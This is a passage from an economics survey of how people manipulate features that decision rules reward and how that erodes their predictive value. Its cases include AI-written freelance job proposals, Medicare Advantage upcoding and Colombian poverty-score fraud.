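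The squared correlation is $\mathrm{Cov}(x,\eta)^2$ divided by $\sigma_\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$. With $k = m\sigma_\gamma/\sigma_\eta$, this simplifies to

$$R^2 = \frac{(1+\rho k\beta)^2}{1 + 2\rho k\beta + k^2\beta^2}.$$

The product $k\beta$ is the standard deviation of the amount by which people manipulate, $m\beta\gamma$, divided by the standard deviation of their natural values. When it equals 1, people differ as much in how far they manipulate as they do in their natural values.

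| $k\beta$ | $R^2$ if $\rho = 0.5$ | $R^2$ if $\rho = 0$ | $R^2$ if $\rho = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.18, with the meaning reversed |

The correlation matters so much because gaming ability has one part that rises or falls with quality and another that is unrelated to it. The unrelated part adds noise to $x$. The related part changes how strongly $x$ responds to quality, so that each extra unit of quality $\eta$ goes with $1+\rho k\beta$ extra units of $x$ on average. At $k\beta = 1$, correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 produce the same amount of noise, but an extra unit of quality goes with 1.5 extra units of $x$ in the first case and only 0.5 in the second. As a result, $R^2$ is 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

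When the correlation is −0.5 and $k\beta$ is 2, people of higher quality manipulate so much less than others that their average $x$ is no higher. If the weight rises further, their average $x$ is lower. The feature then becomes predictive again, but higher values predict lower quality, as they did when only low-ability applicants could manipulate the feature.

Frankel and Kartik suggest that the correlation could well be positive for a college that looks at test scores, because children from better-off families tend to have better schooling and more help preparing for the test. They suggest it could be negative for a shopping site that ranks products by customer ratings, because sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on quality. These are plausible guesses, and a decision maker would need data on natural values and manipulation to check them.

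In this model, manipulation never makes the feature a better guide to natural value. Frankel and Kartik show that the correlation between $x$ and $\eta$ falls as the weight rises from zero, for any $\rho$ between −1 and 1. This is one reason they argue for putting less weight on manipulable data than the best fit would. In the hiring example, by contrast, the feature became more informative when only high-ability applicants acquired it. It could improve because the unmanipulated feature was an imperfect sign of ability, whereas here an unmanipulated $x$ already equals what the decision maker wants to know.

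Manipulation can also add information in the linear model if the decision maker cares about gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik note that the ability to study for a test may predict how well a student does in later courses. Suppose a college cares equally about students' natural preparation and their ability to study for the test, and that the two are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If students don't manipulate, the score reflects only their preparation, and its $R^2$ for the sum of the two is 0.5. If $k\beta$ is 1, the score depends equally on both and predicts the sum exactly.

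### Equal shifts and yes-or-no features

If everyone has the same gaming ability, $\sigma_\gamma$ and $k$ are both zero, and $R^2$ is 1 at any weight. Everyone's feature rises by the same amount, so the differences between people don't change. A rule fitted to the old data will overrate everybody equally, but the decision maker can correct this by refitting once and subtracting the shift. Frankel and Kartik stress that the existence of search engine optimisation or test preparation does not by itself cause the loss of information in their model. Information is lost because some website owners optimise more than others, and some students have better access to preparation.

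This result requires a rule that rewards every extra unit of the feature equally. A rule with a threshold gives only people just short of it a reason to manipulate the feature, so people with the same gaming ability change it by different amounts.

Equal gains preserve the differences between people only if the feature also has room to rise. Suppose coaching adds 20 points to every student's score on a test with a maximum of 100. Students who would have scored 60 and 70 now score 80 and 90, and the examiner can still tell them apart. Those who would have scored 85 and 95 both score 100. Frankel and Kartik call this "pooling at the top".

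A yes-or-no feature is the extreme case, because people who lack it can acquire it, but people who already have it can't go any higher. This is why selling frames at the same price to everyone closed the gap between applicants with and without glasses in the hiring example.

In a small model by Frankel and Kartik, a share $\pi$ of agents have a feature naturally, and the rest can fake it at a cost $c < \pi$. The decision maker estimates the chance that each agent has the feature naturally, and agents benefit from higher estimates. If everyone without the feature fakes it, the best estimate for each agent is $\pi$. This is still worth more to a faker than the cost, so nobody has a reason to stop. With $\pi = 0.4$ and $c = 0.1$, the decision maker estimates 0.4 for everyone, and the average squared error is 0.24, the same as with no data. A decision maker who still takes the feature at face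 value estimates 1 for everyone and has an average squared error of 0.6.

Prendergast and Topel point to a similar problem with ratings. If supervisors rate workers on a continuous scale, the firm can subtract the average bias. But if they can report only that a worker is good or bad, general leniency changes how many workers get each label, which makes it much harder for the firm to tell who performed well.

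### Higher stakes and more observers

Greater rewards make a feature less informative about quality in the linear model because they make people manipulate more. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study this effect in a more general model of signalling. The agent there cares directly about what an observer believes. In the leading example, she chooses $x$ to maximise

$$s\,\hat\eta(x) - \frac{(x-\eta)^2}{\gamma},$$

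where $\hat\eta(x)$ is the observer's estimate of her natural value after seeing $x$, and $s$ is the stakes, or how much a higher estimate is worth to her. As the stakes rise, the agent's behaviour reveals more about her gaming ability and less about her natural value. The same happens when the feature becomes easier to manipulate.

The linear model makes it possible to put numbers on this. If quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the feature's $R^2$ is

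$$\frac{1}{1+k^2\beta^2} \text{ for natural value} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k^2\beta^2}{1+k^2\beta^2} \text{ for gaming ability}.$$

The two add up to 1, so when the feature accounts for less of the variation in quality, it accounts for that much more of the variation in gaming ability. At $k\beta = 3$, a test meant to measure students' knowledge accounts for 10 percent of the variation in knowledge and 90 percent of the variation in their ability to prepare for tests.

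A decision maker who refits the rule will respond to higher stakes by reducing the weight, which offsets part of the loss. In the uncorrelated case, the best-fitting weight is also $1/(1+k^2\beta^2)$, so at a fixed point

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+k^2\beta^2}.$$

If $k$ is 1, the weight settles at about 0.68. Doubling the stakes raises $k$ to 2, and the weight then settles at 0.5. The best-fitting weight equals the $R^2$ for quality here, so that $R^2$ also falls from 0.68 to 0.5, while the $R^2$ for gaming ability rises from 0.32 to 0.5. If the decision maker had kept the weight at 0.68, the $R^2$ for quality would have fallen to 0.35.

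*Muddled Information* also finds that showing the feature to additional observers can make it less informative for those who already use it. Suppose lenders rely on a credit score, and landlords then start to check it too. A good score becomes worth more to borrowers, so they have more reason to open or close accounts to improve it. The score then predicts repayment less accurately, even though the lenders haven't changed their rule.

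In the linear example, adding a second, identical decision maker has the same effect as doubling the stakes, because each extra unit of $x$ now brings the agent two rewards. After both decision makers refit their rules, each puts a weight of 0.5 on the feature and gets an $R^2$ of 0.5, whereas the first had 0.68 on its own. The second gains a useful predictor and has no reason to consider the first's loss. An observer who gives no reward, such as a researcher analysing anonymous scores, does not have this effect, because agents gain nothing by impressing her.

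## What happened to job applications when AI made good writing cheap?

In late 2022, the cover letter suddenly became a much easier feature of a job application to manipulate. Until then, an applicant who wanted to tailor a letter to a job had to read the job description and write the letter. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November, a large language model (an AI system that produces text) could do both in seconds.

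Much of the evidence on how AI changed job applications comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs, such as designing a web page, and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The site's algorithm ranks applicants, mostly by reputation rather than by what they write, but employers make the final choice. Their decision rule is their own habit of judgement. Although this is not a formula, the theory still applies because employers reward a feature that applicants can change.

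### Scoring a tailored proposal

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted on the site between January 2021 and July 2024. They wanted to measure how closely each proposal fitted its job. Training a model to recognise proposals that had won in the past would not have measured this, because which proposals win depends on what employers believe at the time. Nor would counting grammatical errors, since a freelancer can polish one proposal and paste it into many applications.

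A language model answered nine questions about each proposal with a 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about the job, such as whether the freelancer had read the details, avoided stock phrases and understood the goal. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The five job-specific questions counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. A proposal almost identical to another by the same freelancer got zero on those five. The model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

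Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher raised a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the asking price by about $26 (the average was about $150). Employers responded to scores on the five job-specific questions, but Galdin and Silbert found no significant response to scores on the other four.

Employers had good reason to care about these scores. The same freelancer scored higher on proposals she spent longer on, and freelancers who spent longer on their proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could see the proposal but not the time spent on it. This fits Spence's signalling model, where a feature is informative because better workers can produce it with less effort. But freelancers took only a minute and a half on average from opening the job description to applying, and more than three quarters took under two minutes,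 so a writing tool could undermine the signal by matching two minutes of human work.

### Higher scores that predict less

The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the last four months of the data, from 26 March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation | $25.67 | $14.85 |
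| Change in the chance of a five-star completion per extra point | +1.74 percentage points | −0.01 percentage points |

Scores rose, and employers valued them less. The value to employers of a one-standard-deviation increase in score fell from about $26 to $15. This understates the change, because scores had also become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that one extra point was worth about $9 to employers before ChatGPT and about $3 afterwards.

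In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool, which writes a proposal with one click for members on certain paid plans. Employers cannot see who used it, but the site records it. Proposals from this tool had an average score of 11.88, which very few freelancers reached before. When Galdin and Silbert account for whether the tool wrote a proposal, the value of one standard deviation in score falls further, to about $11. They could not see who used ChatGPT or another outside tool.

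The timing also suggests that AI was responsible. Average scores were stable until ChatGPT's release and jumped when the site introduced its own tool, even among freelancers who applied both before and after. Before ChatGPT, applicants who scored three points higher were 30 to 40 percent more likely to get the job. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10 percent after the site introduced its tool.

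The five-star ratings suggest that the feature employers lost interest in had also stopped predicting good work. Before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.74 percentage point higher chance that the freelancer would complete the job with five stars (a coefficient of 0.0174). By 2024 the coefficient was −0.0001, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The freelancer's own qualities still mattered, even though AI can also help with the coding. The time that freelancers spent on a proposal predicted five-star completion almost as well as before. Careful applicants were still the better choice, but they could no longer be identified by their scores. In proposals from the site's tool, the relationship between time and score had reversed, so freelancers who took longer had lower scores.

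These ratings exist only for people who got the job, 1,659 of them in the later period. An employer who picks someone with a poor proposal probably has another good reason to, which makes proposals look less informative than they are. But this problem affects both periods, and proposals were still strongly linked to ratings before ChatGPT.

Proposal scores became more varied after freelancers gained access to AI. Only some freelancers used it, so the differences between proposals depended more on who had used it. Employers could still tell the proposals apart, but the differences were less useful for choosing a freelancer.

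### A simulated market without proposals

The comparison over time cannot show which freelancers lost work, because nobody observes ability directly and much else changed. The average number of applications per job, for example, rose from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, which describes how people make choices and uses their actual choices to estimate what the data do not show. Each freelancer in it has an ability $a$ and a cost $c$ of doing the job. She picks a price $b$ and an amount of effort $e$ to maximise

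$$P(b,e)\,(b-c) - \frac{e^2}{2\exp(a)},$$

where $P(b,e)$ is her chance of getting the job. The last term is the cost of effort, which the model assumes is lower for abler people. More effort raises the expected tailoring score, but chance also affects it.

The model can then infer a freelancer's two hidden numbers from her price and effort. If two people have the same prospects and one works harder on her proposal, effort must be easier for her, so the model infers that she is more able. In data from before ChatGPT, employers valued a one standard deviation increase in ability at about $52. The correlation between scores and ability was 0.55. Other information employers could see, such as reputation and country, explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability.

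Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Able freelancers tend to have slightly higher costs, so they do worse when applicants compete mainly on price. Hiring fell most, by 24 percent, for freelancers in the top fifth for both ability and cost.

Average wages fell by 5 percent in the simulation, and freelancers were 4 percent worse off overall. Employers gained very slightly, because lower wages more than offset the weaker hires. The firm in the hiring example paid a fixed wage, so it had no such savings.

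The 19 and 14 percent figures compare a market where proposals work as they did before ChatGPT with one where they carry no information and everything else stays the same. They don't measure what ChatGPT actually did to hiring; in 2024, employers still gave tailored proposals some weight. The figures also depend on the model's definition of ability, which is inferred from effort on the assumption that effort is easier for more able people.

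### When employers can't tell who used AI

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined the introduction of Freelancer.com's own tool more closely in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. The site launched the tool without warning on 19 April 2023, for members on plans costing at least $8.95 a month. The study covers 5.5 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. The researchers measured tailoring more simply, by how much the important words in a letter overlap with those in the job description.

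Cui and colleagues estimated the tool's effect on individual freelancers by comparing the change among those who had access to it with the change among those who did not. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, a month before the site launched its tool, and GPT-4 may have affected the two groups differently. The comparison therefore assumes that GPT-4's effect had stabilized by the launch.

Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. It also raised the chance of a callback, in which the employer contacts the applicant for a private conversation, by 3.56 percentage points from an average of about 7 percent. This increase of about half is imprecisely estimated, significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent, and it faded after two months. The effect on job offers was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

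The letters became less informative to employers. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51 percent, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers fell by 79 percent. These figures compare the whole market before and after the launch, so they may include the effects of GPT-4 and other changes. But ChatGPT had been available for seven weeks when the data began, so letters may already have become less informative.

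Only 17 percent of letters after the launch came from the tool, which may seem too few to halve the correlation. Cui and colleagues explain how a minority can have a large effect when employers cannot identify it. In their model, the quality of a letter is

$$h = q + \rho A + \nu,$$

where $q$ is the applicant's productivity, $A$ is the boost from the tool, and $\nu$ is chance. The number $\rho$ is 1 for applicants who have the tool and 0 for the others. The employer sees only $h$, and her best estimate of productivity is

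$$E[q \mid h] = \mu_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\big(h - \mu_0 - A\,g(h)\big).$$

Here $\mu_0$ is average productivity, $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are the variances of productivity and chance, and $g(h)$ is the probability that a letter of quality $h$ came from someone with the tool. The employer subtracts the boost times this probability from each letter's quality.

Suppose average productivity is 0, both variances are 1, the boost is 1, and half of the applicants have the tool. Before the tool existed, an employer who saw a letter of quality 2 expected a productivity of 1. Now she thinks there is a 68 percent chance that the applicant had help, and expects 0.66. An applicant who wrote such a letter unaided is worse off. An applicant who used the tool to raise a letter from 1 to 2 is better off, since the employer would have expected only 0.5 before the tool existed.

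Better letters are more likely to have had help, so employers deduct more from them, and the estimates for good and bad letters move closer together. What an employer learns from a slightly better letter shrinks by the fraction

$$\frac{A^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\; g(h)\,\big(1-g(h)\big).$$

The loss is greatest when the employer thinks the applicant was as likely to have the AI tool as not. It is then 46 percent for the boost of 1.36 standard deviations that Cui and colleagues measured. In this model, the loss falls to zero once everyone has the tool, because $g(h)$ is then 1 and the employer can deduct the same amount from every letter.

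But that recovery depends on the tool giving everyone the same boost, and on Freelancer.com it did not. The freelancers who had written the best-tailored letters before the launch gained 27 percent less than those who had written the worst. Even if everyone used such a tool, it would shrink the differences between good and bad writers.

Some kinds of writing help may do little harm. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton on a similar site, where an older kind of software mostly corrected applicants' spelling and grammar. Applicants with this help found more work, and employers were as satisfied as before. Such corrections may make an application easier to read without hiding what employers want to know.

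### When AI makes applicants easier to judge

If AI gave the best applicants the largest boost, it could make letters more informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, worked out how large the difference must be. In their model, the quality of an applicant's letter or pitch is

$$s = a + e_n + G \cdot e_g + \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is effort, $e_n$ is expertise, $e_g$ is how much AI improves this person's pitch, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $G$ is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it is not. The evaluator wants to know $e_n$. Everyone chooses the same effort in equilibrium, so the evaluator can subtract it and effort hides nothing.

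What matters is the covariance between expertise and the AI boost, $\sigma_{ng}$, which is positive if AI helps experts more and negative if it helps non-experts more. Let $\sigma_n^2$, $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variances of expertise, boost and noise. The share of the variation in expertise that the pitch accounts for, or $R^2$, is

$$\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_n^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2} \text{ without AI} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(\sigma_n^2+\sigma_{ng})^2}{\sigma_n^2\,(\sigma_n^2+2\sigma_{ng}+\sigma_g^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)} \text{ with AI}.$$

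The evaluator's average squared error is $(1-R^2)\,\sigma_n^2$. Comparing the two cases shows that AI reduces accuracy if the covariance lies between the cut-offs

$$\sigma_{\pm} = \frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_n^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\left(\pm\sqrt{\sigma_\varepsilon^4+\sigma_g^2(\sigma_n^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)}-\sigma_\varepsilon^2\right)$$

and improves it if the covariance lies outside them. If all three variances are 1, a pitch written without AI has an $R^2$ of 0.5, and the upper cut-off is about 0.37.

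| Covariance of expertise and AI boost | $R^2$ with AI |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

AI improves accuracy only if it helps experts enough more than others to outweigh the noise from differences in the boost that are unrelated to expertise. Pitches must also be imperfect guides to begin with. Without that initial noise, the upper cut-off equals the largest possible covariance, and AI can never improve accuracy, as in Frankel and Kartik's linear model.

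Below the lower cut-off, AI helps non-experts so much more than experts that the non-experts end up with clearly better pitches. The evaluator can then treat a polished pitch as a bad sign. This is unlikely in practice, because the boost from AI would have to vary between people more than twice as much as expertise does.

The model also explains why pitches can become more varied and less informative at the same time. AI increases the variance of the pitches whenever $\sigma_{ng}/\sigma_g^2$ is above −1/2. For example, when all the variances are 1 and the covariance is zero, the variance of the pitches rises from 2 to 3 while $R^2$ falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Scores on Freelancer.com also became more spread out as they became less informative.

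Cowgill and colleagues describe a demonstration by the science communicator Cleo Abram in which AI helped an expert more than a novice. Abram and a professional artist each made pictures with and without an AI image generator, and 3,000 people judged the results without knowing who had made them. The tool improved the work of both, but the artist, who knew techniques and styles to ask for, gained more. Because the demonstration involved only one artist and one novice, it shows that AI can help an expert more, but not how common this is.

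### An experiment with known experts

To measure the covariance, Cowgill and colleagues ran an experiment in spring and summer 2023 with people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. Some of the 343 writers wrote job applications for data science and management consulting, and others wrote pitches to investors for businesses in retail and education. Each writer had experience in one of their two fields and had to pretend to be an expert in the other. They wrote for both fields, first unaided and then with the option of using ChatGPT to improve the text, which produced four texts per person.

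The 801 evaluators had experience hiring or investing in the field. Each read eight pitches, or in a few cases sixteen, and estimated the chance that the writer had really worked in the field, for a total of 6,440 evaluations. The evaluators knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, whereas uncertainty about this drives the loss in Cui and colleagues' model. The experiment may therefore understate what happens when employers have to guess whether an applicant used AI.

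ChatGPT raised the pitches' average rating slightly, from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5. Evaluators thought 45 percent of the writers were experts with or without it, but with it they found it harder to tell which ones were. The published counts imply that without ChatGPT, evaluators gave experts a 47 percent chance of being experts and non-experts a 42 percent chance. With ChatGPT, the figures were 47 and 44 percent.

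Cowgill and colleagues report that screening errors rose by 4 to 9 percent. The uncertainty of the evaluators' answers rose by 4 percent, and the squared difference between their answers and the truth rose by 9 percent. Both figures come from analysing the measures on a logarithmic scale. Without that step, the average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. Answering "50 percent" every time would have given an error of 0.25, so the evaluators were poor judges even before ChatGPT.

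To estimate the covariance, Cowgill and colleagues compared the ratings of each writer's pitches in the same field with and without ChatGPT. The difference is the writer's boost from ChatGPT, which they could compare with her actual expertise.

| Writers | Covariance | Experts' extra boost, in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.012 | −0.05 |
| From English-speaking countries | −0.034 | −0.14 |
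| From other countries | +0.056 | +0.22 |

The last column follows from the covariance because half of the pitches came from experts. For the whole group, ChatGPT helped non-experts very slightly more, but this difference is uncertain ($p = 0.072$). The estimates for the two separate groups are much more certain ($p < 0.001$ in each).

Cowgill and colleagues suggest that native English speakers can question ChatGPT about an unfamiliar field until their pitch sounds convincing. People with weaker English may find this hard, but experts among them will know their field's English terms and can use them to direct the tool. Consistent with this, experts from non-English-speaking countries changed their pitches more than non-experts did when given access to ChatGPT.

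By one measure, ChatGPT made evaluations more accurate for writers from non-English-speaking countries and less accurate for those from English-speaking countries. The logarithm of the squared error fell by 0.17 for the first group and rose by 0.17 for the second. The evaluators' uncertainty, the other measure of accuracy, shows no significant difference between the groups. ChatGPT improved the average rating less for writers from non-English-speaking countries, although the model predicts a larger improvement when experts benefit more. The experiment gives some support to the idea that AI can help evaluators, but only for one group and on one measure.

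### What employers relied on instead

On Freelancer.com, employers relied more on reputation, which freelancers earn through past jobs and AI cannot write for them. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between review scores and callbacks rose by 5 percent. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the amount employers would pay for a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation rose from about $28 to $46, while their sensitivity to price hardly changed.

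Cui and colleagues point out that relying on reputation makes it harder for newcomers to get started. Of the freelancers who applied for the coding jobs after ChatGPT's release, 84 percent had never won a job on the site. A good proposal used to be one way for them to show what they could do.

Evaluators in the ChatGPT experiment also wanted more information from other sources. Asked about hypothetical payments, they said they would pay about $39 for a background investigation or market research to check a pitch written with ChatGPT, and about $37 to check one written without it. When Cowgill and colleagues later asked the participants with hiring experience which costlier source of information they preferred, about half chose an interview.

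Evidence from Upwork, another large freelance site, suggests a broader change. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers with 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They had no data on proposals but could see freelancers' profiles, including self-descriptions, education, work history, reputation and hourly rate. For each quarter, they measured how much each kind of information helped predict how many contracts a freelancer would get. They then compared work that AI can help with a great deal, such as translation, with work that it can hardly help with.

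After ChatGPT's release, the importance of everything except price fell by 7.8 percent in the most exposed type of work, relative to unexposed work, while the importance of price rose by 1.1 percent. But most of the 7.8 percent drop follows from the method, because the contributions have to add up to predicted demand, and demand for the most exposed freelancers fell by about 7 percent. The more informative results are that price became more important even as demand fell, and that education and reputation lost about as much importance as freelancers' own descriptions.

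The ease of writing well with AI can explain why employers trust a freelancer's description of herself less, but not why they would care less about a degree or good reviews from past clients. Siddiq and Zhang explain this by arguing that AI narrows the differences in the work itself. If a weaker translator with AI delivers nearly the same text as a stronger one, a client has less reason to pay for the stronger one. Credentials may still show who is more skilled, but skill makes less difference to the result. This effect is not gaming, because AI has changed the outcome as well as the application.

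The Upwork results seem to conflict with those from Freelancer.com, where reputation became more important. This may be because the studies cover different sites and kinds of work, and only Siddiq and Zhang compare exposed work with unexposed work. Employers may also have first turned to reputation when they could no longer trust proposals, and later stopped paying for differences in skill that AI had reduced. No study has followed both proposals and reputation for long enough to test this.

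### Do the findings hold for newer AI?

The experiment and the study of Freelancer.com's tool both used data from 2023, and Galdin and Silbert's data end in July 2024. AI models have improved a lot since then. The basic finding probably doesn't depend on how good the model is, because writing a tailored proposal already took almost no effort with the early tools, and better models can't reduce that effort much further.

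The size of the effect is harder to generalize. In 2023, most letters on Freelancer.com were written without the site's AI tool, and employers had to guess which ones had used it. As more applicants use AI, employers may have less guessing to do, and the remaining loss of predictive power will depend more on whom AI helps most. The writers in the 2023 experiment also started from their own drafts, which contained whatever they knew about the field. An applicant who lets a current model write the whole letter may put much less of her own knowledge into it.

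The covariance could have moved in either direction. A model that needs little guidance may give non-experts a convincing letter on the first attempt, in any language, and remove the advantage that experts from non-English-speaking countries had in 2023. A model that prompts applicants for details of their experience and uses them could instead help experts more. Cowgill and colleagues note that AI companies can influence the direction through product design.

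Employers may also now want applicants who are good at using AI. Cowgill and colleagues assume that an employer wants expertise and not skill in using AI, but if the job involves working with AI, a good AI-assisted application could be evidence that the applicant will do it well. Cui and colleagues found a hint of this even in 2023. Most freelancers submitted the tool's drafts with little or no editing, but a given freelancer was more likely to get an offer when she spent longer editing. One standard deviation more editing time was associated with a rise of 0.31 percentage points in the chance of an offer, about half the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. The editing may not be the cause, because freelancers may have put more work into the applications they had the best chance of winning.

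## What do health payments, poverty scores and lending show?

Researchers can often show that people changed a feature because a formula used it. It is harder to show that the feature then predicted less well, because that requires a separate measure of the outcome, such as the client ratings in the research on AI-written job applications. Studies of public programmes have found a lot of manipulation and estimated its cost, but few had such a measure.

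### Diagnoses that raise an insurer's pay

Medicare is the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service, while under Medicare Advantage the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) explains that the government adjusts this amount using the diagnoses the insurer reports. Insurers get more for sicker members, so they have less reason to avoid enrolling them.

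In this decision rule, the insurer is the agent, the features are its members' recorded diagnoses, and the type is how much each member's care is likely to cost. A regression gives each condition a weight, and a member's weights go into a risk score that sets the payment. The formula has 115 variables for health conditions (Kaur, Patil et al., 2026, *Strategic Feature Selection*). The government fits the weights to records from traditional Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors and hospitals. But Medicare Advantage insurers have a reason to record more diagnoses, a practice health economists call *upcoding*, and some pay contractors to search medical charts for diagnoses to add.

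People who choose private Medicare plans may be sicker, so higher scores in those plans would not prove upcoding. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by measuring the average score of everyone in a local market, across both traditional Medicare and private plans. When people switch to a private plan, the health of the whole market stays the same, so the average should change only if their scores do. The average rose as private plans gained market share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their share rises by 10 percentage points and the average score by 1 percent. The people who switched must then have scores about 10 percent higher than before. Geruso and Layton estimate that private plans raise members' scores by 6 to 16 percent. The method assumes that health did not happen to worsen where private plans were growing. UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs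 in excess of 2 billion* (2015) reports that the highest scores came from insurers owned by physicians, who also make the diagnoses.

The latest estimate of the cost is in MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. It projects that the government will spend $76 billion (14 percent) more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. More intensive coding adds only $22 billion. Another $57 billion comes from *favourable selection*, which means that people who cost less than their scores predict are more likely to join private plans. Without these two effects, the private plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare. Favourable selection is also a failure of prediction, but it can happen without anyone changing a feature.

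MedPAC expects Medicare Advantage risk scores in 2026 to be about 10 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The government cuts all Medicare Advantage scores by 5.9 percent, the legal minimum, which leaves them about 4 percent too high. Insurers' supporters dispute such figures. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry-backed Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites an analysis in which leaders of the agency that runs Medicare put the difference in coding at only 1.5 to 2 percent.

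Insurers inflate their scores by widely different percentages, so a larger uniform cut would not correct the error. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (Kronick and colleagues, 2025) compared coding across 697 contracts from 193 insurers. According to Fortune's *Medicare Advantage's diagnosing tactics made insurers like UnitedHealthGroup $33 billion richer* (2025), the study found that UnitedHealth Group received $13.9 billion, or 42 percent, of the $33 billion in extra revenue. MedPAC estimates that in 2024, eight organisations had scores more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare levels, while 16 percent of members were in plans that coded less than the government's cut allows for.

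Suppose the formula would pay $10,000 for a patient whose insurer codes as traditional Medicare does. After the 5.9 percent cut, that insurer gets $9,410, while one that inflates the same patient's score by 20 percent gets $11,292. A uniform cut can save money, but it can't remove this difference of nearly $1,900, which comes from the insurers' coding rather than the patient's health.

These studies measure inflated scores and excess payments, but not how much worse the scores have become at predicting the cost of care. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* comes closer to measuring this, because it compares the scores with death rates, which insurers can't change by recording more diagnoses. If the members of two plans die at the same rate but one plan has much higher scores, the difference probably comes from coding.

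MedPAC attributes the higher scores partly to fraud and partly to insurers documenting conditions more fully than doctors in traditional Medicare do. Even a correct diagnosis can make the prediction worse, because the weight on a condition reflects the costs of traditional Medicare patients whose doctors recorded it. If doctors in traditional Medicare tend to leave out mild cases and insurers record them, the formula will overpay for those patients.

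In 2024, the government began to phase in a new version of the formula that is less sensitive to coding. Kaur and colleagues report that the new version dropped protein-calorie malnutrition and angina pectoris (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart). It also gave diabetes with complications the same weight as diabetes without them, so insurers no longer gain by recording the complications. MedPAC estimates that the new version lowered the difference in coding by 2.9 percentage points in each year of the three-year phase-in. The smaller difference saves money, but it doesn't show that the new scores predict costs better, because a condition that insurers can exaggerate may still have helped to predict costs. Kronick and colleagues have proposed going further by dropping the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to the difference in coding.

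### A poverty score that officials learned to lower

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed millions of people for the Census of the Poor. A formula turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education and household members into a score from 0 (the poorest) to 100. In cities, a score of 47 or less qualified a family for subsidised health insurance. The central government designed the questionnaire and the formula, but local officials ran the interviews and processed the answers.

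Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp drop in the distribution of poverty scores appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold around the time local officials received the scoring formula. An earlier version of the study, which covers about 18 million city residents, reports that the government explained the formula to local officials some time after July 1997. From 1998 on, far more people scored just below the threshold of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003.

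Camacho and Conover tested other explanations for the drop. They applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had much less to gain from a low score, and found no drop at 47. The formula itself does not make scores just below the threshold more likely, since the scores from its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers are smoothly distributed.

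The records also contain direct signs of fraud. One municipality reported interviewing about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationwide, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to others'. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 household survey. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers rather than the scores directly.

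Camacho and Conover suspect that local politicians manipulated scores to win votes. The drop at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been close, but only in the six months before a mayoral election. A family's ability to get a lower score therefore depended partly on local politics, which had nothing to do with need, and this added noise to the score.

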